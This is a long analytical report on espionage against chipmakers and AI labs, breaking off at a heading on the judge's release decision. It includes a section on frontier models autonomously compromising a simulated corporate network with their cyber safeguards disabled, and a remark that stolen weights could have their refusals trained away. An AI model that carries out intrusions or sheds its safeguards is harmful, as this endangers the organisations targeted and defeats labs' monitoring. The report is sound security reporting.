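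Investigators found the evidence by accident in 2022, about six years after Park filled his notebook. They were investigating a leak of technology for chipmaking machines, and one suspect was a former Samsung department head surnamed Kim, who had been CXMT's first head of development. When they seized the contents of a server, they found a presentation file containing photographs of Samsung's 18-nanometre recipe. After his arrest, Park complained to a colleague that Kim had taken photographs despite being told not to.

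| Person | Alleged or proved role | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | CXMT's first head of development | Six years and a 200 million won fine on appeal in July 2025; the Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026 |
| Jeon | Managed equipment investment at CXMT | Seven years in April 2026; admitted wrongdoing during his appeal |
| Yang and two colleagues | CXMT's second development team | Charged in October 2025 |
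| Park | Copied the recipe by hand, according to investigators | A fugitive in China, under an Interpol red notice |

The appeal court had reduced Kim's seven-year sentence partly because he cooperated, according to Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025). The Supreme Court objected that the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and disclosing the secrets. In Jeon's case, the judges found that he had used technology he knew came from Samsung. They also doubted that the company had properly compensated its staff for keeping its secrets, and counted this in his favour.

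Jeon denied everything at his first trial. In September 2026 he apologised to Samsung in the appeal court and testified that he was "100 per cent" sure CXMT's recipe was Samsung's. He had also said in a statement that CXMT's chief executive pressed former Samsung engineers to bring the recipe. Most of the other defendants, who are presumed innocent, say they did not know anyone had obtained the recipe illegally, and that former Samsung engineers built the process by pooling their experience and memories.

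Jeon's testimony is important but has limits. He bought equipment and did not design processes, and a defendant who confesses on appeal usually hopes for a shorter sentence. He inferred his conclusion from a 2018 order, in which CXMT bought 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once, enough for the production line's full target capacity. Jeon was certain that no company would do so unless it had a recipe that was sure to work. His reasoning is plausible, though a state-backed push to build capacity quickly might produce the same order. Jeon was also working out what his company's leaders believed from what they bought, as other employees could.

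Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone, according to Chae. They put the total damage to South Korea in the tens of trillions of won, according to Domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage*. CXMT now has about 5 per cent of the world DRAM market, as Yoo Ji-hye reported in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출* ("Memory technology leak causes tens of trillions in damage", 2026). These estimates of damage depend on how much CXMT would have sold with a process it had developed itself, which nobody can observe. The damage is large if CXMT would otherwise have entered the market two years later with a worse product, but much larger if it would never have entered at all.

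### Why files alone rarely make a chip

A recipe specifies what to do at each step, but two machines of the same model can behave slightly differently, and each one drifts as its parts wear. Engineers compensate by adjusting temperatures, timings and gas flows, often relying on tacit knowledge, which is skill they acquired by doing the work and can't easily write down. This knowledge is most useful when something goes wrong. A fault at step 80 may show up only when the finished chip fails a test weeks later, and someone has to guess which of the hundreds of earlier steps to check.

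The number of steps makes small errors very costly. CXMT's recipe had 615. Suppose that each step leaves a chip undamaged with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The share of chips that survive all of them is then *p* multiplied by itself 615 times:

| Chance that a chip survives each step | Share of chips that survive all 615 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 54% |
| 99.99% | 94% |

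Real faults aren't independent, and some matter much more than others. Still, a team that follows a stolen recipe almost perfectly could end up with almost no working chips to sell. Getting from 99 to 99.9 per cent largely takes the kind of fine adjustment that experienced engineers know how to make.

CXMT's history fits this. According to Jeon, the company's first 18-nanometre recipe was poor. After Park joined, the team quickly completed all 615 steps and hardly changed their order again. Park brought his notes with him, so we can't tell from this how much of the improvement came from the notes and how much from Park himself. But the notes covered about 600 steps in 12 pages, or about 50 a page, whereas Micron needed 233 pages for an older process. Park and his colleagues therefore probably supplied a lot of the detail from memory or worked it out again.

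CXMT also needed about seven years to reach mass production, even with the notes and a team of former Samsung engineers. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports testimony that the leak let CXMT skip years of research. Both can be true, because a new company starting from nothing might have needed much longer than seven years.

UMC and Jinhua seemed to value people at least as much as documents. According to the indictment, UMC had Micron's files by the spring of 2016. That October the two companies still held a recruiting fair in northern California for engineers with semiconductor experience, and the next day Chen and others visited three chip equipment makers. When the Entity List cut off Jinhua's supply of machines and foreign engineers left, the company's production plans collapsed.

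In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president who had joined Intel. TSMC said there was a high likelihood that he had leaked secrets, but it based its case on a non-compete agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025). The allegation of leaking is unproved. Non-compete agreements help companies guard against losing employees who take no documents but are very good at the job, a situation that trade-secret prosecutions handle badly.

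The documents are still valuable, especially when combined with experienced engineers. An engineer who has a competitor's recipe knows which of many possible approaches worked, and can avoid years of failed experiments. The explanation of why Micron changed its steps would have been particularly useful, because engineers usually don't write such reasons down.

Model weights have much less of this protection, because a thief with suitable computers and competent engineers can run them without perfecting a factory process.

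### The engineer who copied files at ASML and NXP

On 10 July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a 43-year-old Russian engineer to three years in prison. He had worked in the Dutch chip industry from 2015 to 2024, including at ASML and at NXP, which makes semiconductor components. The court did not publish his name, but The Moscow Times' *Dutch Court Sentences Russian to 3 Years for Sharing Microchip Technology* (2025) identified him as German Aksenov.

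According to the court's statement, reported in NV's *Prison time for Dutch man who leaked semiconductor designs to Russia* (2025), Aksenov used his access to his employers' networks for more than four years to download files he did not need for his work. Prosecutors said he put them on a USB drive and an external hard disk. Over about 18 months, he shared technical details of how to set up chip production lines with a person in Russia.

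The court treated this as "technical assistance" that breached EU sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025). The exchange lasted eighteen months, though the files alone could have been handed over in an afternoon. Because it is hard to build a production line from documents, the recipient was probably also getting continuing advice from someone who could answer questions. The public accounts do not describe the conversations in enough detail to be sure.

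The reported link to Russian intelligence is weaker than many headlines suggested. Prosecutors said Aksenov was expected to hand files to an agent of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Press reports claimed he had sold the data to the FSB for €40,000, but according to Jessica Lyons of The Register, prosecutors could not prove a sale. The court acquitted him of receiving payment. Euronews (2025) describes the recipient only as a person in Russia, but The Moscow Times opened its report by stating that he had transferred the technology to Russian intelligence.

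The prosecutors did not need to prove an FSB connection, because sanctions law forbids giving certain help to people in Russia or for use there, whoever they work for. Nor did they need to prove intent to benefit a government, the issue on which the American charges against Ding failed. The court said that sharing such technology could strengthen Russia's "military and strategic capabilities", according to AFP's *Dutch court jails 'chip spy' Russian for three years* (2025), but that statement does not identify who received the technology.

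Aksenov denied the charges. The Netherlands will ban him from entering the country for 20 years after his release, according to The Insider's *Dutch court jails Russian engineer for 3 years over tech espionage*. The July 2025 judgment is the latest publicly known step in the case.

### TSMC's 2-nanometre process and a Japanese supplier

TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips in the world, including Nvidia's AI processors. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people on suspicion of stealing trade secrets about its 2-nanometre process, then its newest. Fortune (2025) reported that one of the six had worked for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that is among the largest suppliers of chipmaking tools and has TSMC as one of its most important customers. The link to a Japanese supplier was unexpected because observers were used to thefts with some connection to China. Tokyo Electron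 dismissed an employee of its Taiwanese unit and said it was cooperating.

The central figure was Chen Li-ming, who had left TSMC to join the unit. The court found that he used his friendships with former colleagues to obtain TSMC's secrets, then photographed and copied them and passed them on to help his new employer, according to an Associated Press report carried by WOKV. Prosecutors said the aim was to win more equipment orders from TSMC. A toolmaker that knows exactly what a new process requires can adjust its machines to suit it before its competitors do.

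On 27 April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and four others, three of them former TSMC employees, to shorter terms. It also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit NT$150 million, about $5 million, as The Standard reported. The court suspended the fine for three years and ordered the unit to pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury, according to *TSMC 2nm trade secret leak case fined NT$150 million* (AI News, 2026).

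Tokyo Electron maintains that it was not involved as an organisation and that no confidential information leaked. In May its Taiwanese unit said it would not appeal the ruling (Wen-Yee Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). That decision ends the company's case but is not an admission that its managers ordered the theft. A supplier that depends on TSMC for orders has good reason to pay rather than appeal.

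### How far the evidence reaches a state

The cases range from proved dealings with a state-owned company to no suggestion of a foreign government at all.

| Case | Who received the information or stood to gain | Evidence of a state link |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | UMC, and allegedly Fujian Jinhua | UMC admitted developing DRAM for Jinhua, a state-owned company; the court acquitted Jinhua |
| Samsung | CXMT | The reported evidence concerns CXMT's managers and Korean recruits, not a Chinese government agency |
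| ASML and NXP | A person in Russia | Proved contact with that person; FSB involvement alleged but not established |
| TSMC | Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit | None alleged |

The Micron indictment alleged that Chinese officials attended the California recruiting fair, and that the mayors of two Chinese cities joined the visits to equipment makers the next day. If so, local government was openly promoting a factory in which the state had invested billions. Mayors in many countries promote local factories, and the presence of these officials doesn't show that they knew about Micron's files.

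CXMT's case is harder to classify as state or commercial espionage. Memory chips were a national priority in China, so the government stood to benefit from the company's success whether or not any official knew how it got its recipe. Korean prosecutors did not have to settle the question, because the charges concern the transfer of a "national core technology" abroad, and the recipient can be a private company. Taiwan likewise used its National Security Act against people who were helping a supplier from a friendly country sell machines. A conviction under these laws therefore does not by itself show that a foreign government was involved.

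The sentences weren't consistently harsher when a state was involved, either. Chen Li-ming received ten years for helping a Japanese toolmaker, and Aksenov received three for helping someone in Russia during a war. Jinhua was the only recipient in the four cases that prosecutors charged in court as an instrument of a foreign state, and it received no sentence.

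## Break-ins and phishing against AI labs and the experts around them

In the chip cases, the people who took the secrets had worked for the companies that owned them. Outsiders have also tried to get into AI labs, and one succeeded at OpenAI in early 2023.

### The hacker in OpenAI's staff forum

In 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its AI technology, the New York Times reported on 4 July 2024, citing two people familiar with the break-in (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports*, 2024). The details came from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the source code or the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models (Paganini, *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach*, 2024).

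Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* describes the staff forum as a place where employees talked about upcoming technologies and features for ChatGPT, so the hacker may have learned something about the company's plans as well as its designs. If the hacker was reading the forum before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the posts may have revealed what the model could do before the public knew. This is uncertain because the Times dated the break-in only to "early last year".

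OpenAI's executives told the board about the hack and told employees at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, according to Verdict.

The first reason follows the logic of American breach-notification laws, which mostly protect personal data. A private company that loses only its own secrets often has no duty to announce it. The second reason is harder to assess because OpenAI relied on its own judgement and did not go to the FBI, which could have compared the break-in with others and checked classified intelligence. As in Ding's case, a government could also have obtained the material afterwards, though there is no public evidence of that.

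GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* reports that some employees still worried that if a private individual could get in, foreign adversaries could too. After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets, the Times reported. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. Aschenbrenner said the company had accused him of leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined the company.

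That reply confirms that an incident occurred, so the story no longer depends only on two unnamed people. It doesn't settle who was right about the company's defences in general. The break-in partly supports Aschenbrenner, because if OpenAI was right about the hacker, someone without a state's resources reached technical details the company wanted to keep private.

After the all-hands meeting, the company's several hundred employees kept the break-in out of the newspapers for about 15 months, until the Times report. That is mildly encouraging for a lab with a secret to keep, although a foreign intelligence service has more ways of getting people to talk than a reporter does. The delay also means that a short list of known break-ins is weak evidence that there have been few.

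### SweetSpecter's messages to OpenAI staff

In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint reported that a Chinese-speaking group had sent phishing emails to fewer than ten people, all with ties to the same "leading U.S.-based artificial intelligence organization", according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). The organisation was almost certainly OpenAI. That October OpenAI disclosed that a group known as SweetSpecter had targeted some of its employees in May, and its account included a copy of the email, supplied by Proofpoint.

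OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes hackers who posed as ChatGPT users needing help. They attached a file that appeared to list error messages. Opening it would also have installed a program that let the hackers control the computer, take screenshots and copy data. Screenshots of an engineer's messages and calendar could show what a team was building and when it expected to finish.

OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source it called credible. Its security staff contacted the employees they believed the hackers had targeted, and found that existing controls had stopped the emails before they reached corporate accounts. OpenAI described the attempts as failures. But the hackers had also emailed employees' personal accounts, which company filters don't normally protect, and OpenAI did not say what happened to those messages.

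OpenAI linked SweetSpecter to China only tentatively, calling it a "suspected China-based adversary" and relying partly on an assessment from a source it did not name. The group had emerged in 2023, and researchers had previously seen it target political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. Those targets suggest a government customer, because few other buyers would want such information, but they do not show which government. Security companies usually lack the intercepts and informants behind official attributions, so their judgements are generally weaker. Bloomberg (2024) reported that China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations of hacking.

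SweetSpecter was also using ChatGPT. While studying the servers behind the emails, OpenAI found accounts that used the same infrastructure. Their users had asked about software vulnerabilities and requested variations on a job recruitment message and themes that would interest government employees. These requests gave OpenAI, the hackers' target, a record of what they were working on. OpenAI banned the accounts and concluded that its models had given the group nothing it could not have obtained from public sources.

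### Posing as insiders to reach policy experts

In February 2026, someone posing as a senior Anthropic employee emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. The subject line was a request for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). The sender belonged to a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 and first described publicly on 1 October, in *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026).

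From 8 July the group also posed as Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Later it used the name of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert (Mascellino, 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*). The first messages contained nothing harmful and invited the recipient to join a nonexistent AI policy committee or to help with a Senate committee's report on AI export controls. Anyone who replied then received a link to a fake login page designed to capture their account. By then the victim had agreed to take part and was expecting documents.

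One recipient was Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a research centre on media, technology and democracy. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), he told Reuters that the invitation from "Parker" had "felt slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in the field and learned that the sender was an impostor. The real Parker knew of one other person who had received a suspicious message in her name.

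Proofpoint saw the AI campaign reach fewer than ten people at a few organisations. TA419 had been trying to steal passwords from think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. Analysts had found no confirmed break-in or data leak from the AI campaign but warned that it could be larger than they had seen, according to InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* ("Spies behind an Anthropic mask", 2026).

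Proofpoint attributed the activity to a China-aligned group based on the malware, the servers, and a choice of targets that fits Chinese intelligence priorities. Parker thought the allegation of Chinese involvement made sense. China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

### What the targets suggest about the motive

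A policy analyst's mailbox is more likely to hold draft recommendations, private comments on proposed rules, and messages from officials and lab employees than chip designs or model weights. Proofpoint saw "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Stan's summary left out "alone", which makes the conclusion stronger than the evidence allows, because the group may want technology as well.

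A rival government can get useful warning from papers like these. Suppose American officials plan to ban sales of an AI chip to China in six weeks and send the draft rule to three outside experts for comment. A spy who can read one expert's email would learn about the ban early enough for Chinese companies to stock up on the chip.

If a lab consulted outside advisers about its plans, spies could target the advisers too. TA419 has targeted law firms, universities and think tanks, where many such advisers work. Recruiters on job sites can approach the same people without breaking into anything.

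Still, the public evidence on TA419 mostly shows interest in the US government's plans, not a lab's. The February email came closest to a lab's intentions because it concerned military use of Claude, but the hackers sent it to an outsider who may have known little about what Anthropic would decide.

TA419 may have chosen these targets as part of wider spying on American policy. Mascellino reported that Proofpoint regards the AI campaign as an extension of the group's existing focus on defence, national security, energy and foreign policy. In 2025 suspected Chinese hackers impersonated John Moolenaar, the chair of the House of Representatives' China committee, in emails to people involved in trade negotiations, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025). A government that already spies on American trade and energy policy would probably add AI policy once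 it became important, even if it had no special interest in the labs' plans.

The hackers could also have wanted to use the experts' accounts to reach other people, in which case the eventual goal could still be technology. For example, a lab employee would find an email from a think tank colleague's real account much more convincing than one from a stranger. Policy experts may also just be easy targets, since many publish their email addresses and regularly receive invitations from people they have never met.

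It is also partly circular to use this campaign as evidence of what Chinese intelligence wants, because Proofpoint linked the group to China partly on the basis that its targets matched China's known priorities. The malware and servers are separate evidence of that link.

The most likely explanation seems to be routine intelligence collection on American policy. Even so, spies reading a policy expert's mail for other reasons would find anything a lab had told that expert.

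None of these three episodes is a confirmed state intrusion into a frontier lab. Someone broke into OpenAI in 2023, but the company did not believe a state was responsible. In 2024, SweetSpecter's emails did not reach corporate accounts, and TA419's known targets in the AI campaign were outside the labs.

### How AI is making intrusion cheaper

SweetSpecter got little help from ChatGPT in 2024, but by late 2026 the best models could carry out much of an intrusion on their own. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed.

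Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, so it is a reasonable stand-in for part of an AI lab. The institute built it with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and had experts review its security. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, it had no weaknesses planted for models to find. The models had to plan an attack, find their own route through the network, and recover from failures.

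GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs at a median cost of about $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

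The conditions of the test were more favourable than a real intruder would face in some respects, and less so in others.

| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards | The public versions would refuse or limit some of the help |
| The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it | A real team might notice the attack and stop it |
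| A setup error gave the models too much access to internal systems, though no login credentials | They started roughly where an intruder would be after getting a foothold |
| The models had no internet access | They could not look things up or download tools |
| The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users | It offered fewer ways in, but there was less to search |

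The setup error and the missing security team matter most for espionage, because they mean the test doesn't show that a model can get into a lab from outside or stay there unnoticed for months. A spy following a lab's plans as they develop needs to do both. The institute still called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could probably do more than this network required.

The security company Irregular also evaluated the models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category.

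Low prices help a spy less than they might seem to, because every attempt is a chance to get caught. Suppose that a lab's security team has a probability *d* of noticing any one attempt, independently of the others. The probability that *n* attempts all go unnoticed is then (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* is 5 per cent, the figures at $168 an attempt are:

| Attempts | Cost | Chance that nobody notices any of them |
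|---|---|---|
| 1 | $168 | 95% |
| 20 | $3,360 | 36% |
| 100 | $16,800 | 0.6% |

Any government can afford a hundred attempts on a lab, but at that rate the lab would almost certainly detect at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, since a security team that catches one will look harder for the rest. Cheap intrusion is therefore probably more useful for making one attempt on each of a hundred law firms, consultants and think tanks, many of which have nobody watching their networks at night.

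AI has had a more modest effect in real attacks than in tests, but the evidence has changed quickly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that, in September 2026, attacks had not risen to match the record number of security fixes that software companies were issuing. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency said AI was making attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to run. It added that they were not exploiting any new weaknesses, so organisations can still prevent many of these attacks by fixing known faults promptly.

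NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. A government that already employs expert hackers may benefit mainly by having them cover many more targets. A government with few experts could gain proportionally more.

The labs have some control over this because they can monitor how customers use their models. Thesis9 reported that OpenAI told The Guardian it had tightened the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra before launch and required extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access for security work. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign that used Claude (CNA, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). But the NCSC found that attackers were also using cheap open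 models, which they can run on their own computers, and buying access to commercial models from illegal resellers. A state that stole a frontier model's weights could also run the model without the lab being able to monitor it, and could probably train away its remaining refusals.

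## The recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room

SweetSpecter and TA419 worked from outside the labs and relied on email. In October 2026, US prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a microphone in a room where the company's leaders met. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, faces one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty in November. The allegations come from prosecutors and OpenAI and have not been tested at trial.

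### The device behind the television

Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and joined OpenAI in July 2025. He was not authorised to enter the executive conference room or take part in meetings there, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The timeline below also draws on Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the allegations about 5 October.

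| Date in 2026 | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| Before 28 September | Alfozan uses a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars |
| About 28 September | He installs a recorder in the executive conference room |
| 30 September | OpenAI staff find the recorder |
| 5 October | A camera films him entering the room and apparently looking behind the television; security staff open a bag he left in another room and find his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder |
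| 9 October | The FBI arrests him |
| 12 October | The date of his one-way ticket to Riyadh |

The recorder was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. The port presumably supplied power, so nobody would have had to come back to change a battery. The recorder's contents were encrypted. It's unclear whether OpenAI's staff found it by chance or while sweeping the room for devices.

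The FBI believes that Alfozan used an AI chatbot on his wife's account to help plan the device (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes some of the queries, which were about how to build a recorder that ran continuously and saved audio to a memory card, make it start when someone spoke, listen live through a web browser, encrypt the card, and recover the recordings after removing it.

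OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had evidence that Alfozan planned to place others around the office, according to Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). The chatbot queries suggest that the device was homemade, in which case an engineer could have built it without the backing of an intelligence service.

By 5 October OpenAI had known about the recorder for five days and may have been watching the room to see who came back for it. A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* wrongly describes footage from that day as showing Alfozan planting the device, which staff had already found.

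The charge covers trying to use a device as well as using one, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the recorder picked up any speech, that anyone discussed a trade secret, or that a foreign government would benefit. The eavesdropping law protects private conversations on any subject, so it fits the theft of a lab's intentions better than the trade-secret laws do. But a conviction would establish very little about what Alfozan learned or whom the information was for.

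### What a listener could learn

According to the complaint, meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans and nonpublic information about OpenAI's technical progress, capabilities, priorities, strategic decisions, commercial relationships and dealings with governments. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that executives also used the room to brief government officials and business partners. Ding's files contained almost nothing of this kind. The OpenAI case is the only one on the public record that centres on what a lab's leaders say to each other.

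A recording can be more informative than the minutes of the same meeting. Suppose five executives decide to hold back a new model until June so that a government agency can use it first. The minutes might give only the decision and the date. Someone with the recording might also learn that two of the five objected, that the date depends on finishing a data centre, and that the agency had asked for a longer delay. A rival government could then judge how firm the plan was and which part was easiest to disrupt.

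A microphone also doesn't capture the slides, and an outsider may struggle to follow people who work together every day, because they refer to projects by nicknames and leave sentences unfinished. Executives float ideas that they drop a week later, so someone who hears only one meeting may mistake a suggestion for a decision. The audio would contain no model weights and probably not enough technical detail to copy anything complicated.

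Some of what the recorder captured would quickly lose its value. OpenAI held its DevDay conference in San Francisco on 29 September, the day after the recorder was allegedly placed. If executives spent the 28th discussing the next day's announcements, that part of the recording was worthless before anyone could collect the card.

The chance of recording something important depends heavily on how long the device stays in place. Suppose that leaders discuss a secret plan once a week, on a random weekday, and use this room half the time. A recorder that runs for two weekdays has a 20 per cent chance of catching a discussion, while one that runs for eight weeks has a 99.6 per cent chance, because it would miss them all only if all eight took place in other rooms.

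Somebody used to have to listen to all the audio from a long-running recorder. Six hours of meetings a day for 20 working days comes to 120 hours and roughly a million words, which would take one person three working weeks to play back. Transcription software can now quickly turn that audio into text, and a language model can search the text for every mention of a release date or a foreign government. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had started doing something similar.

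### Whether any recording left the building

The audio on the recorder that OpenAI found on 30 September probably never left the device. OpenAI had already had the recorder for several days when Alfozan allegedly came back to look behind the television.

The device could still have transmitted audio while it was running. A recorder with a working live-listening feature can send audio over a wireless network to someone in another building, and the chatbot queries covered this. OpenAI also mentioned the device's "audio-monitoring capabilities". But prosecutors have not publicly alleged that Alfozan listened live.

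Prosecutors disclosed in a court filing, which newspapers reported on 23 November, that investigators had found dozens of other recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that many of them included discussions that may contain trade secrets. Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of some, which he had sorted by date and content. Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), a Swedish summary of the American coverage, lists the meetings' subjects as customers, AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government.

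Prosecutors wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" Alfozan recorded many meetings that he did not attend and had no authority to record. His absence matters legally because federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, even secretly.

Dozens of meetings would be a lot for one recorder to capture in about two days. If the allegation is right, Alfozan had probably been recording for longer or in more places without OpenAI noticing. The company's quick discovery of one device would then be much less reassuring than it seemed in October.

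To produce a transcript, someone has to copy the audio off the recorder and run it through software. If Alfozan did that on his own laptop or through an online service, the recordings left the company's control, and quite possibly the building. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). It is unclear from the coverage whether the uploads included any recordings. No recording is publicly known to have reached another person, in Saudi Arabia or elsewhere.

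After the arrest, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement, made in October before prosecutors disclosed the other recordings, did not mention conversations.

### The Saudi connection

Prosecutors presented most of their evidence about Saudi Arabia in October, while arguing that Alfozan would flee if released. Throughout 2025 and 2026 he often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom they did not name. This person repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI initiative in the kingdom and wrote in May 2026 that "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement. He had also said he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

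The two were still in touch on 5 October, the day the camera filmed him in the conference room. They wrote to each other often, so the date could easily be a coincidence. Focal News reported that Alfozan was also in contact with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry.

| Prosecutors' evidence | Defence's answer |
|---|---|
| Frequent contact with a Saudi royal about working in the kingdom | OpenAI encouraged his dealings with Saudi Arabia |
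| One-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October | He bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for about two months of paternity leave |
| His wife and infant son left the day after his arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official bought | His wife was willing to return and had a US visa valid until 2033 |
| The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail | He would put up nearly all his own assets, about $1 million |
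| He had at least two Saudi bank accounts and savings from a decade in the technology industry | He had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had a citizenship interview in November |

If OpenAI did encourage the contact, the messages look much less suspicious, because an engineer who knows influential people in Riyadh could be useful to a company that wants customers and investors there. It is harder to see why OpenAI would have encouraged him to discuss leaving for a Saudi competitor or partner, and its encouragement of the contact would not explain a recorder behind a television.

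The travel evidence is mixed too. Alfozan bought the tickets before the device was discovered, so he can't have planned the trip in response. But investigators found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, that included finding an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son. That looks more like a move than a long visit. However, someone leaving for good has little reason to pursue American citizenship, although Alfozan would have had to fly back in the middle of his leave for the November interview.

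The tickets and the bail offer are also better evidence of whether he would flee than of whether he was spying. A government might pay to bring an agent's family home, but it might do the same for a well-connected citizen whose wife was alone abroad with a baby. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reported the prosecutors' allegation that the Saudi government had offered its support with no strings attached, which would be consistent with either explanation.

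No filing alleges that the Saudi government directed Alfozan, and prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. In their October memo, they wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They added that the investigation could lead to more serious charges.

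The private motive is plausible on its own. An engineer about to join a Saudi AI venture would be worth more to it if he knew what OpenAI charged its customers, what it planned to build and which governments it was talking to. Ding's case followed roughly this pattern, and even his written plans for state customers did not prove that he stole for a government's benefit. The public evidence against Alfozan includes a job offer from someone close to the Saudi state, but no request for secrets.

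The method is also weak evidence that no intelligence service was directing Alfozan. A service would probably have supplied its own equipment, and would have told him not to leave his wallet in a bag with a second recorder. But services also use amateurs, and sometimes take what volunteers offer without training them.

Senior officials went further than the charge on the day the court unsealed the complaint. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats", and FBI Director Kash Patel called such work one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Neither said Saudi Arabia was behind the recorder, so their remarks are not an official attribution.

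### Why the judge released him

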